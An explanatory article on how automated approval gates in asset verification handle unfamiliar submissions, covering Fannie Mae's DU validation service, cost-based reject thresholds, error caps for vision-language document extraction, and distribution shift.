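# Automated approval gates in asset verification and how they handle unfamiliar submissions

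## What an asset-verification gate decides

Asset verification means checking that an asset exists, that it belongs to the person who claims it, and that its condition or value is as stated. Mortgage lenders do it before counting an applicant's savings toward a down payment, insurers before covering a building, public agencies before paying a benefit that depends on what someone owns, and marketplaces before listing an expensive item. Software now does much of the checking. A submission is the claim about one asset together with the documents, photographs and data feeds that support it. An approval gate, or gate, consists of a rule and the models that supply its inputs. It approves a submission, blocks it, or refers it to a person.

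Designers build gates around the submissions they see most often. A gate may approve an unfamiliar submission without having tested anything, or stop it for being unfamiliar without anyone learning that this was the reason. Both failures are easier to see in a gate whose owner has published its rules, such as one in the American mortgage market.

### One claim of savings, followed through

Fannie Mae is a US company that buys mortgages from lenders. Lenders run applications through its underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter (DU), which returns a recommendation on the loan. An optional part of DU, the DU validation service, compares the income, employment and asset information the lender has entered for an applicant with data from an outside vendor. The terms are in *B3-2-02, DU Validation Service* (2025), a topic in Fannie Mae's Selling Guide, which sets the conditions under which the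 company buys loans.

Suppose an applicant wants to buy a house and states that she has $60,000 in a checking account and a savings account. DU has a figure for how much money she must show, which it labels Total Funds to be Verified. Say it is $48,000. (These amounts are invented.)

The borrower first has to agree to the data pull. According to Fannie Mae's *Introduction to Asset Validation* (2023), she follows a link to the vendor's site or a secure portal, searches for her bank, enters her online-banking credentials and picks the accounts to count. She does not have to give the lender those credentials. If she refuses the data pull or the search does not find her bank, Fannie Mae's *Using The Service* advises the loan officer to go back to collecting documents. Otherwise the vendor retrieves the account data and sends the lender a report, which for a purchase must cover the most recent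 60 days of activity.

The lender reads the report, discusses any discrepancy with the applicant, enters the applicant's assets in DU and submits the file with the report's reference number. Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that DU then fetches a duplicate report from the vendor, rather than using the lender's copy, and makes its own calculation. For assets, the central test is whether the total DU computes from the report equals or exceeds Total Funds to be Verified. Fannie Mae keeps the more detailed logic in a reference guide that requires a login.

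That inequality tests whether the applicant has enough money, not whether the amount she claimed was right. If the report shows $52,000, her assets can pass even though she claimed $60,000. The lender must still resolve the $8,000 discrepancy, because Fannie Mae requires lenders to investigate and resolve any conflicting information. If she turns out to need $50,000 at closing instead of $48,000, the lender has to document liquid assets to cover the difference.

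DU returns one of three results.

| Result | When DU issues it | What the lender does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated | The report supports the information in DU | Keeps the report as documentation and complies with any other DU messages |
| Not validated | The report does not fully support the information in DU | Obtains the additional documents that the DU message specifies |
| Unable to validate | DU cannot access the report's data, or the report holds too little data | Obtains the documents that the DU message specifies |

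Our applicant's result would be "validated" if the report showed $52,000, but "not validated" if it showed $40,000, in which case the lender would need more documents. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-4.2-01, Verification of Deposits and Assets* (2022), these are ordinarily two months of statements for a purchase, or a form that the bank completes, signs and sends directly to the lender. The applicant might have another $10,000 at a bank that the report left out, and statements would prove it. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-4.4-02, Requirements for Certain Assets in DU* (2022), the documents DU lists are only a minimum, and the lender must judge whether a borrower's case calls for more. "Unable to validate" could result from a simple error such as a wrong reference number, which the lender can correct before resubmitting.

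None of the three results ends the application. Whichever one DU returns, it still uses the lender's figures for its underwriting recommendation, and Fannie Mae lets the lender count assets that DU did not validate if the lender documents them in the usual way. The asset check therefore has one kind of approval, two kinds of referral and no block. The two referrals separate evidence that falls short from evidence that DU could not use. If a gate had only one refusal code, an applicant with too little money would look the same in the records as one whose report never arrived.

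### What the lender gets for it

A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae makes representations and warranties, which are contractual promises that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules. If Fannie Mae later finds a significant defect, it can press the lender to buy the loan back. But according to Fannie Mae's *A2-2-04, Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026), once DU has validated the loan's assets, the company will not enforce the lender's promises about whether those assets cover Total Funds to be Verified, or about the integrity of the data in the vendor's report.

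Relief on data integrity is probably the more valuable of these to a lender. A lender can also use a vendor's report outside the validation service, but it is then accountable to Fannie Mae for the integrity of the information. With a validated result, Fannie Mae takes on the risk of bad vendor data. This gives the lender less reason to examine the report closely, but the conditions on the relief give it more. DU must have given the loan its "Approve/Eligible" recommendation, the lender must resolve every DU message, and the loan must close by a stated date. Most importantly, the relief lapses if the file contains contradictory information that, properly investigated, would have changed what the lender entered. For example, a lender cannot rely on a validated result from the week before if it has a letter from the applicant saying that she has spent the savings.

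Fannie Mae reports on its *DU Validation Service* page, based on internal data, that loans with at least one digitally validated component are 33% less likely to produce defects. This is encouraging, but the figure does not separate the effect of the check from the effect of sorting out the easy cases. A borrower with a salaried job and an account at a large bank is more likely to get a validated result, and probably had a simpler file to begin with.

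### Existence, ownership, condition and value

A gate that "verifies an asset" may be testing any of four claims: that the asset exists, that the claimant owns it, that it is in the stated condition, and that it is worth the stated amount. Verifying one claim generally leaves the others unverified.

Verifying that an asset exists does not establish who owns it. A vendor's report can show beyond doubt that an account holds $52,000, but the account may belong to the borrower's brother, so Fannie Mae requires the lender to confirm that the borrower is an account holder. Even then, the balance might be a loan from a friend, so Fannie Mae's *B3-4.2-02, Depository Accounts* (2022) obliges lenders to investigate any indication of borrowed funds. The validation service automates some of this for purchases. When a large deposit needs explaining, DU issues a message with the amount, the institution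 and the account number. When assets validate and no such message appears, the lender need not document any large deposit, so the absence of a message works as an approval.

For a financial asset, condition means whether the owner can use the money for the purpose at hand, which is a separate question from ownership. An applicant may own a retirement account whose terms allow withdrawals only when she leaves her job, retires or dies. When an application includes retirement assets, DU issues a message telling the lender to check for such limits. If the lender finds one, it has to remove the account from the application, get a new report without it and resubmit. Similarly, a self-employed borrower can own a business account and still damage the business by emptying it, so the lender must analyze the business's cash flow.

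An automated check can accept a house's appraised value without settling its condition. Fannie Mae's Collateral Underwriter gives appraisals a risk score. Fannie Mae's *A2-2-06, Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2026) relieves the lender of responsibility for whether the appraisal reflects market value if the score is 2.5 or below, on most one-unit homes. The lender remains responsible for the description of the property, including the condition and quality ratings. An appraiser values a house as described, so if the description leaves out rotten roof timbers, the appraised value can be wrong even when every comparison with neighboring sales is sound.

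An approval can also cover a property's condition without confirming its value. Under an option that Fannie Mae calls "value acceptance + property data", the company accepts the lender's estimate of value for a refinance, or the contract price for a purchase. The lender warrants that the property is safe, sound and structurally secure, but does not warrant its value. Fannie Mae says it does not warrant that the estimate is the actual value either, so a buyer can still overpay for a house in perfect repair.

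(There is one real dependence among the four. Nobody can own an account that does not exist, so a proper test of ownership also settles existence. Value does not even do that much: a statistical model will return a price for a house that burned down last week, as long as the address and floor area are still on file.)

### The terms

So far as Fannie Mae describes it, DU's asset check uses written rules and arithmetic. Many other gates depend on models that learn from examples, and later sections return to two kinds. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, read invoices and bank statements. Automated valuation models estimate a property's price from its location, features and past sales.

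The training distribution of such a gate is the mix of submissions that its builders used to train its models and calibrate them (adjust their scores against known answers). It includes both the kinds of submission and how often each occurs. A standard submission is of a kind that was common in that mix, such as a PDF statement from a large national bank. An unfamiliar submission falls outside the mix. For example, a photographed passbook from a small savings cooperative would be unfamiliar to a gate whose builders used only PDF statements. For a gate of written rules, the closest equivalent is the range of cases that the people who wrote the rules had in mind.

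When a model reads a submission, it typically also produces a confidence score, meant to indicate how likely the reading or the claim is to be correct. The gate compares that score with a threshold chosen by the gate's owner, who might set it to approve at 0.95 or above and refer everything else. Collateral Underwriter's 2.5 is also a threshold, but it applies to a risk score, so low numbers pass. A confidence score of 0.97 can be read as "right 97 times in 100" only if someone has checked that this holds for similar submissions.

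An asset-verification gate can make two kinds of error. It can approve a false claim, which is a false approval, or block a true one, which is a false block. The gate can also refer a submission to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Referrals take time and add to wage expenses, so the gate's owners have a reason to keep them rare.

### Rubber-stamps

A rubber-stamp is an approval given without an effective test, so the gate would have approved the claim even if it were false. An honest claim can therefore be rubber-stamped, in which case the approval causes no loss and isn't counted as an error. A false approval is not necessarily a rubber-stamp, because an effective test can still miss some false claims. For example, a gate that catches 99 of every 100 forged statements has an effective test, even though it approves the remaining one.

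An auditor can detect a rubber-stamp gate by taking a submission it approved and constructing versions in which the claim is false, changing the evidence only as much as a real falsehood would. If the gate approves the false versions about as often as true ones, it has no effective test for that claim.

Whether a gate rubber-stamps can only be judged for a specific claim, as our applicant's savings show. If her accounts held only $30,000, the bank's data would show that, the inequality would fail, and DU would not validate. The approval therefore rests on a real test of the amount. But if the balance were unchanged and $30,000 of it were a loan from a friend, deposited 90 days before the report and with no repayments yet, a 60-day report would not cover the deposit. DU would receive the same data whether the money was hers or borrowed, so it would have to return the same result. On whose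 money it is, the approval is a rubber stamp. This is not really a fault in the software but a limit Fannie Mae has accepted, since the paper route for a purchase also covers only two months, and a lender who learns of the loan some other way has to follow it up.

A cheaper method is to verify a sample of approvals again by an independent route, such as a call to the bank. This finds false approvals but misses rubber-stamped approvals of claims that happened to be true, so a clean sample from an honest population proves little about the gate. In its quality-control advice, Fannie Mae recommends reverifying assets to learn about a lender's overall risks. However, it does not require lenders to reverify assets after closing if DU, the gate in this case, has validated them, though it reviews some loans itself after buying them.

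### Silent blocks

A silent block is a stop caused by unfamiliarity, where no person receives the case and neither the gate's log nor the notice to the applicant gives that cause. To detect one, a tester can replace the unfamiliar feature with a standard one and resubmit, without changing the claim or whether it is true. If the stop disappears, unfamiliarity caused it. The tester can then check whether the log or the notice gives that cause and whether any person received the case.

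In one example from the employment side of the DU validation service, an applicant's employer appears as "Fannie Mae" on the application and as "Federal National Mortgage Association" on the vendor's report. Because the names do not match, DU does not validate her employment. The loan officer changes the name to the one on the report and resubmits, and the mismatch no longer blocks validation. Her job did not change between the two submissions, so the stop was caused by the unexpected wording of her employer's name.

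DU issues a message that gives the mismatch as the reason for the stop. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026) confirm that the message also names the active employer found in the report. The lender can then verify the job in other ways. Without the message and these alternatives, the applicant would see only "declined", and the same mismatch would be a silent block. To address the cause, Fannie Mae scheduled improved name matching for October 2026.

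A harder case arises before DU validates anything. For most vendors, the validation service runs only if the lender has entered a report's reference number. An applicant whose bank does not appear in the vendor's search has no report or reference number, so DU returns no validation result for her. Her application can still proceed because the loan officer asks for statements, but an evaluation that counts only the service's results would omit her.

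### Neighboring cases

Several different events look like a silent block to the applicant. One is a correct refusal, in which the gate stops the submission because the evidence counts against the claim. If our applicant needs $48,000 and has only $40,000 in total, putting her statements into a more familiar format would not change the result.

A proper referral sends the case to a person and records the reason. Many referrals result from the written limits of Fannie Mae's validation service, which accepts only assets in US dollars at US or state regulated institutions and does not cover bonds or stock options. The service also requires a commission history of at least 24 months, while Fannie Mae's general policy lets a lender count commission income with a history of 12 to 24 months if other factors make up for the short record. A borrower with 18 months can therefore satisfy the policy and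 fail the automated check. Fannie Mae tells lenders this and has them document the income by hand. The gate can reasonably be stricter than the policy as long as a person reviews the cases that meet the policy but fail the check.

Some errors are ordinary mistakes on standard submissions, such as when a loan officer mistypes a number or a model reads a 3 as an 8 on a clean statement from a large bank. These mistakes can cause both false approvals and false blocks, but unfamiliarity doesn't cause them, and the usual remedies (better data entry, more training examples of the same kind) should reduce them.

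A silent block can also fall on a false claim. If the photographed passbook is a forgery but the gate stops it only because it has no template for passbooks, the outcome is right, and an owner who counts errors will be satisfied. It is still a silent block, and the next member of that cooperative will get the same refusal for a genuine passbook.

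## How a gate is designed for standard submissions

The owner of a gate should have a reason for setting its approval threshold at 0.95 rather than 0.90 or 0.99. The usual method for choosing a threshold comes from machines that read checks. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on how to recognize numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn printing could make a numeral ambiguous, and a machine that had to choose would sometimes enter the wrong figure. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, let the machine reject the character instead.

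In Chow's method, the designer assigns a penalty to each combination of true character and decision, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In his example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a 9. For each character it scans, the machine computes the expected penalty of every possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest.

### From costs to thresholds

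An asset claim is a simpler case than a numeral, since it is either true or false. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given everything in the submission. Suppose that a false approval costs the gate's owner $2,000, a false block $400 and a review $20. Suppose also that correct decisions cost nothing and that reviewers are always right, which a later section will question. (The amounts are invented.) The expected costs are then:

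- approve: 2,000 × (1 − p)
- block: 400 × p
- refer: 20

Approving costs no more than a review when 2,000 × (1 − p) is at most 20, which means p is at least 0.99. Blocking costs no more than a review when 400 × p is at most 20, which means p is at most 0.05. The gate refers everything in between to a person. At p = 0.97, for example, approving would cost $60 on average, blocking $388 and reviewing $20, so the gate refers the claim even though it is very probably true.

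Without reviewers, the gate would have a single threshold at about 0.83, where approving and blocking both cost $333. A review is therefore worth buying at any price below $333, but the band of scores referred to reviewers shrinks to nothing as the price approaches that figure. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, found the same effect with a neural network that diagnosed diabetes. He tried seven sets of penalties and benefits, and in four of them rejecting cases brought no gain, since a rejected case also gives up the benefit of a correct diagnosis. When he doubled the penalty for errors, a narrow reject band opened between scores of 0.20 and 0.25. At eight times the original penalty, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the network rejected 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of those without.

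*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a simpler rule for when every error costs the same and correct decisions are free. The machine should reject a submission whenever the probability of its most likely classification is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. With the $20 review and the $2,000 false approval, t is 0.01. Chow proved that the error rate under this rule cannot exceed t and that, at the margin, each additional rejection prevents t errors on average. At t = 0.01, an owner who tightens the threshold slightly pays for 100 more reviews to prevent one more error, and those reviews cost $2,000, the same as the error. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints this paper and Chow's earlier one.

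Chow also showed that the owner can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. An item that the machine accepts with a 0.996 probability of being correct contributes 0.004 expected errors, and the owner adds these up. This works only if the probabilities are right, so Chow proposed comparing the calculated curve of errors against rejections with the observed one. If the two disagree, something is wrong with the model's assumptions.

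In practice the estimated probabilities are never quite right, which is why Tortorella thought Chow's rule "rarely applicable" as it stands. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study using remote-sensing images, showed that the rule stops giving the best tradeoff once these estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that a score needs. They study systems that check a language model's answers with a cheap automatic test and can also use an expensive one, such as a human expert. They prove that if the cheap score is calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.97 are true 97% of the time, some policy with two thresholds is optimal. Such a policy rejects claims below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to the expensive test. The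 score must also help separate true claims from false ones. If 97% of claims are true, a gate that gives every submission a score of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated, but with the costs above it refers every submission, at $2,000 per hundred.

That gate lacks sharpness, the tendency to give scores close to 0 or 1. A sharper gate, also calibrated and with the same average score of 0.97, might give 90 of every hundred submissions a score of 0.995 and the other ten 0.745. It would approve the 90, at an expected cost of $10 each, and refer the other ten, reducing the total expected cost from $2,000 to $1,100.

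### Coverage and selective risk

Many owners cannot put a dollar figure on an error, or do not trust their scores as probabilities. They can instead look at what each threshold would have done to past submissions. Coverage is the share of items that the gate approves automatically. Selective risk is the error rate among those approvals. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the usual formal definitions, which for a gate come to

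- coverage = approved items ÷ all items
- selective risk = wrong approvals ÷ approved items

The table below describes a hypothetical gate that receives 1,000 submissions, 70 of them false, and approves or refers each one. The last column uses the same $2,000 and $20 figures as before.

| Approve at or above | Approved | False claims approved | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors and reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
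| 0.99 | 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% | $14,000 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 8 | 70% | 1.1% | $22,000 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 30 | 90% | 3.3% | $62,000 |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 70 | 100% | 7.0% | $140,000 |

Lowering the threshold raises both coverage and selective risk. Reviewing all 1,000 submissions would cost $20,000, so only the strictest threshold in the table saves money.

An owner who looked only at selective risk might miss this. For example, a cap of 1.2% would permit the 0.95 threshold, even though the 200 submissions between 0.95 and 0.99 include six false claims. Approving those 200 costs $12,000, while reviewing them would cost $4,000. The threshold meets the cap because selective risk averages them with 500 much safer approvals. Chow's rule avoids this averaging because it is applied to each submission's own p.

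The tradeoff in the table exists only because the score ranks true claims above false ones. If it ranked them at random, every threshold would leave selective risk near 7%, and a stricter one would only send more claims to review. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1.0 for a perfect one. Heng and Soh show that the ideal score is the likelihood of seeing such an input among the cases the model gets right, divided by its likelihood among the cases the model gets wrong. No other ranking gives a lower selective risk at the same coverage. Any rescaling that keeps the order does equally well, so a score can rank perfectly and still be useless as a probability. For example, halving every score would preserve the ranking but invalidate a threshold that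 the owner had derived from costs.

A gate for handwritten land records in Bengali has one of the simplest designs in use. Staff review every page that a vision-language model transcribes, and the gate sets how thorough the review is. A page passes to the lighter review only if every field on it scores at least 0.99. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed were wrong, and that 97.2% of the wrong pages went to full review. Nearly every record with owners' details also got a full review, because those fields reached 0.99 on only 0.6% of pages.

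### Inside a bank's gate

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has a more elaborate design. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for what banks call straight-through processing, in which software handles a document without human review. A vision-language model reads a page, such as an invoice, and returns values for fields like the invoice number, due date and total. The gate then approves each value or sends it to a person, with no option to block it.

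The gate estimates only the probability that the model has returned the right value for the field, which is different from p in the cost rule. A forged invoice that the model reads correctly should score well, so an asset-verification gate would need other evidence that the document is genuine.

Models of this kind usually return a value without its location on the page. The gate finds the location with optical character recognition (OCR), older software that turns images of print into text and records where each word appears. It converts the model's value and the OCR text to a common format, so that "1,200.00" matches "1200", then searches the text for the value. If it finds no match, the value may not be on the page, which is a strong sign of error. Several matches make the value ambiguous. In the bank's tests, the gate located between 85% and 98% of values, depending on the documents and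 the model.

It then takes 34 measurements of each value, in three groups that Jin and colleagues call channels.

The perception channel uses 11 measurements to check whether the print was legible and the reading plausible. They include the sharpness, contrast and height of the print, how far the model's reading differs from the OCR text, and the number of easily confused characters, such as 0 and O or 5 and S. The model's stated confidence is also one of the 11 measurements.

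The layout channel (15 measurements) asks whether the value sits where that field normally appears. The gate looks for a nearby label, preferring a word to the left on the same line and otherwise one directly above. It records the value's position as

z = (center of value − center of label) ÷ height of label

Dividing by the label's height makes z the same for a large scan and a small one. The gate predicts z from earlier documents with similar layouts. To find them, it divides the page into a 32 by 32 grid and marks each cell that contains text, ignoring what the text says. It then retrieves the 50 earlier documents whose marked cells overlap most with these and builds a probability distribution for the field's position, giving the closest matches the most weight. If the retrieved invoices all have the due date just to the right of its label, the distribution is narrow, and a date at the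 foot of the page scores badly even if the print is clear. The distribution widens when there are few similar documents, and if there are none, the gate uses the field's usual position across the whole collection.

The validation channel (8 measurements) applies rules to the content. It checks that a date is possible, that net plus tax equals gross, and that an international bank account number satisfies its checksum. It also records whether an independent vision-language model returned the same value.

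A statistical model called LightGBM combines the 34 measurements into one probability. It adds up the outputs of 200 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the ones before it, using past readings that people have marked right or wrong. Jin and colleagues then calculate how much each measurement raised or lowered a given score. A reviewer can see, for example, that a field came to her because few earlier documents resembled this one, whereas a block with no recorded reason would not tell her this.

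Earlier work also fused many signals. The closest is Nitesh Kumar's *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), in which a language model reads each document twice, once to find particular fields and once to list whatever values the page contains. A classifier then combines the disagreements between the two passes with OCR and image-quality signals. Readings in its top confidence band were 99.1% accurate, 25.8 points above the overall rate. Kumar measured this accuracy on test data, whereas Jin and colleagues wanted a bound on the error rate.

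### Capping the error rate

Why not take past readings with known answers and pick the loosest threshold that keeps errors within the target? The trouble is that some thresholds look good by luck, and a search for the loosest one tends to find them. The land-records study tried something similar. A threshold of 0.965 was the lowest to reach 99% accuracy on the validation pages, and on the test pages its accuracy was 98.7%. (That shortfall is small enough to be chance, but the search does push in this direction.)

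Jin and colleagues use a procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The owner chooses a cap on selective risk, α, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that its selective risk is above α, and the data have to refute this. For a yes-or-no error like a misread field, the test works as follows.

1. Take a calibration set, which is a sample of readings with known answers that played no part in training the score.
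2. Start from a strict threshold. Count the calibration readings it would approve, and the errors among them.
3. Compute the probability of seeing that few errors, or fewer, if the true error rate were exactly α. If this is δ or less, the threshold passes.
4. Move to the next looser threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold that approves 100 calibration readings passes with at most 5 errors, and one that approves 1,000 passes with at most 87. The allowed error rate is below 10% to leave a margin for luck, and it moves closer to 10% as the sample grows. A threshold that approves fewer than 22 readings cannot pass even with no errors, and lowering the error cap α to 1% raises that minimum to 230. The minimum matters for rare field types because the bank's gate controls errors separately for each type.

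Testing hundreds of thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Stopping at the first failure prevents this. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true risk is above α only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold keeps selective risk at or below α.

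The guarantee holds even if the score ranks submissions badly, in which case the procedure certifies only thresholds that approve very little, or certifies none. The guarantee does require the calibration readings and future readings to be independent draws from the same distribution. A later section covers what happens when they are not.

### What the gate achieved

Jin and colleagues tested the gate on documents from three public collections: 500 real invoices (DocILE), 200 synthetic invoices (FATURA) and 200 advertising order forms (VRDU). Two vision-language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, read the documents. They got only 52% to 64% of fields right, so a bank that approved everything would have had an error rate of at least 36%.

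The models' own confidence signals barely helped, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74, while the fused score reached 0.90 to 0.99. At a 10% error target, the gate approved 0.1% to 7.0% of fields using the models' own signals. The full system, which also chooses between the two models' readings when they differ, approved 49% to 72%. The table gives the percentage of fields approved. In cells with two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second is for Gemini.

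| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% target | Fused score, 10% target | Full system, 5% target | Full system, 10% target | Full system, 20% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocILE | 1.6 / 0.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| FATURA | 0.1 / 7.0 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| VRDU | 2.9 / 0.1 | 60.5 / 66.9 | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

Even with a perfect score, a gate could not approve every reading. It would approve all the correct readings and then add wrong ones until it reached the error limit, so at a 10% limit its coverage would be the share of correct readings divided by 0.9. For Qwen on the synthetic invoices, this maximum is 66.9% and the fused score reached 66.3%. Coverage there is limited by Qwen's reading accuracy, and a better gate would gain almost nothing. On the real invoices, the maximum is 57.4% and the fused score reached 39.3%, so the score still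 has room to improve.

A procedure that maximizes coverage under an error cap will tend to produce about as many errors as the cap allows. Qwen read 60.2% of the synthetic fields correctly and the gate approved 66.3%, so at least 6 of every 66 approvals were wrong.

One of the weak signals in these tests was repeated sampling, also called self-consistency. It involves asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and trusting answers that recur. Jin and colleagues asked five times. In four of the six combinations of collection and model, agreement among the five answers ranked readings worse than the model's stated confidence did.

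Sampling detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next, because agreement measures how consistent the model's answers are. If the model reads a blurred digit sometimes as 3 and sometimes as 8, the answers will split. But if it mistakes another date on the page for the issue date, it can return the same wrong date every time. If the probability of that mistake is 98% on each attempt, all five answers will agree on the wrong date about 90% of the time.

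In an example from Jin and colleagues, Gemini was asked for the issue date on a broadcaster's confirmation form and returned August 6, 2020, with a stated confidence of 0.995. That was the print date in the page footer, and the issue date was July 21. The print was crisp, so the perception channel did not count against this reading. But issue dates seldom appear in footers, and the fused score was 0.083. Qwen returned the correct date, which scored 0.943, and the system kept it.

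The layout channel also had the most influence, accounting for 49% of the total effect on scores, against 39% for perception and about 12% for validation. In all three collections, the strongest single measurement was the number of similar documents the gate found in its index. A high score therefore reflects, to a considerable extent, a page's resemblance to those already in the index.

### From fields to documents

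A target of 10% is loose for a bank. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved value a critical error, yet the strictest target they report is 5%. At that target, the full system approved 28% of the fields on real invoices. Some of the errors are trivial, such as when Qwen returned a company's name with a radio station's call sign attached.

People act on whole documents, though, and errors accumulate across fields. If a gate approves eight fields from a bank statement, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9^8, or 43%, which leaves a 57% chance of at least one error. With a 5% error rate per field, the chance of at least one error is still 34%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.6% per field.

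Errors on one page are probably not independent, since a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. The share of statements containing an error could range from 10%, if errors always spoiled every field together, to 80%, if no statement had more than one. A cap on field errors allows any share in that range, so a lender can learn little from it about how many applicants' files are sound.

An owner can avoid the problem by making the document the unit of approval. The land-records gate does this by giving each page the score of its least confident field. The procedure from Angelopoulos and colleagues would also work if an error were defined as at least one wrong field in a document, but coverage would fall, and the calibration set would need enough documents, not just enough fields.

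### Choices that depend on the past

A few of the gate's checks work as well on a document nobody has seen before as on a familiar one. Net plus tax equals gross on any invoice, and an account number's checksum does not depend on the bank's earlier paperwork. But these rules added little in the tests, where the errors were mostly well-formed values and the documents had no numbers with checksums. Most of the design relies on future submissions resembling past ones:

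- The thresholds of 0.99 and 0.05 follow from average costs. An owner who worked them out from losses on small savings accounts would approve too readily when the asset is an office building.
- The fused probability assumes that each measurement means what it meant in the training data. Jin and colleagues point to banks' large stocks of approved documents as a source of training labels, but those would leave out whatever kinds of document the bank used to turn away.
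- The search for a label looks to the left and then above. On a form in Arabic, where labels usually stand to the right of their values, it would often pick the wrong word.
- The rule for comparing amounts treats a point or comma as a decimal mark only if one or two digits follow it. Kuwaiti dinars have three decimal places, so 1.250 dinars would become 1,250, and a reading that had lost the decimal point would count as correct.
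- The layout channel needs similar documents in its index. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it adds little for a new template. They expect the gate to send such pages to a person, and they consider truly new templates rare in a bank's work.
- The comparison between two vision-language models helps only while the models make different mistakes. An unusual form could mislead both in the same way.
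- The cap on selective risk applies to fields drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. If a supplier missing from that set starts to send a tenth of the invoices, the cap no longer follows from the mathematics.

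## What it means to lie outside the training distribution

The error cap on OCBC's gate assumes that future documents come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Documents can depart from that distribution in several ways, which call for different responses.

Let x be a submission and y the right answer about it, for instance whether the applicant may count the money toward her down payment. P(x) is how often each kind of submission arrives, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the submission. Researchers distinguish three changes:

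- Covariate shift: P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The gate receives different submissions, while the rule linking a submission to its right answer stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
- Semantic shift: a submission belongs to a class for which the model has no label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" and receives a picture of an airplane.
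- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not. The same submissions keep arriving, but some of them now have a different right answer.

(The terminology varies. Hodge and colleagues call the arrival of a new class "label shift", *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) calls it concept shift, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats concept and semantic shift as one thing.)

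Covariate shift can cause a gate to make errors even though the correct rule for judging submissions stays the same. The model learns only an approximation of that rule, and only for the kinds of submissions in its training examples. For other submissions, its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

A submission can also combine two of these changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as independent axes. For a gate trained on PDF bank statements, a phone photograph of a trust deed involves both shifts, since the format and the document type are both new.

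### Rare and ambiguous cases

A rare case may lie inside the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues consider a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's intended domain, but a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, even though the model may not have learned to recognize that sign.

If a gate's calibration set contains three passbooks among 10,000 documents, passbooks are rare but not new. The error cap includes them but barely limits errors on them, since the gate could misread all three and raise its overall error rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

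An ambiguous case is one where the submission fits more than one answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that more training data may not help, because the inputs may lack the information needed to decide. For example, under Fannie Mae's *B3-4.3-04, Personal Gifts* (2026), a borrower may use a gift from a relative or a longtime mentor but not from the real estate agent in the sale, and the donor must sign a letter saying that no repayment is expected. A bank statement might show the same $15,000 deposit in all of these cases. Training the gate on more statements would not resolve the ambiguity, but the donor's letter might.

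A single confidence score does not separate ambiguity from novelty. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) use a method that can, in principle, tell them apart. For a yes-or-no question, it tries each answer in turn and measures how unusual the submission would be with that answer, compared with past examples. If only one answer is plausible, the model gives it. If both are plausible, the case is ambiguous, and if neither is, the case is novel. The method can still miss a novel submission that happens to resemble past examples of one answer. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat, because it learned only the features that separate the two animals.

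### Five submissions

The table applies these definitions to five submissions.

| Submission | Kind of case | Right outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A genuine statement from a bank founded last year | Covariate shift | Approve if the bank or a data feed confirms the account; otherwise refer |
| A trust deed uploaded in place of a statement | Semantic shift | Refer, and ask for evidence of the balance |
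| An ordinary statement after the rules on gifted deposits change | Concept shift | Decide under the new rules; refer until the gate applies them |
| A blurred statement in a familiar format | Illegible | Ask for a clearer copy |
| A forged statement that copies a familiar format perfectly | Standard in appearance, but false | Check with the bank, then block |

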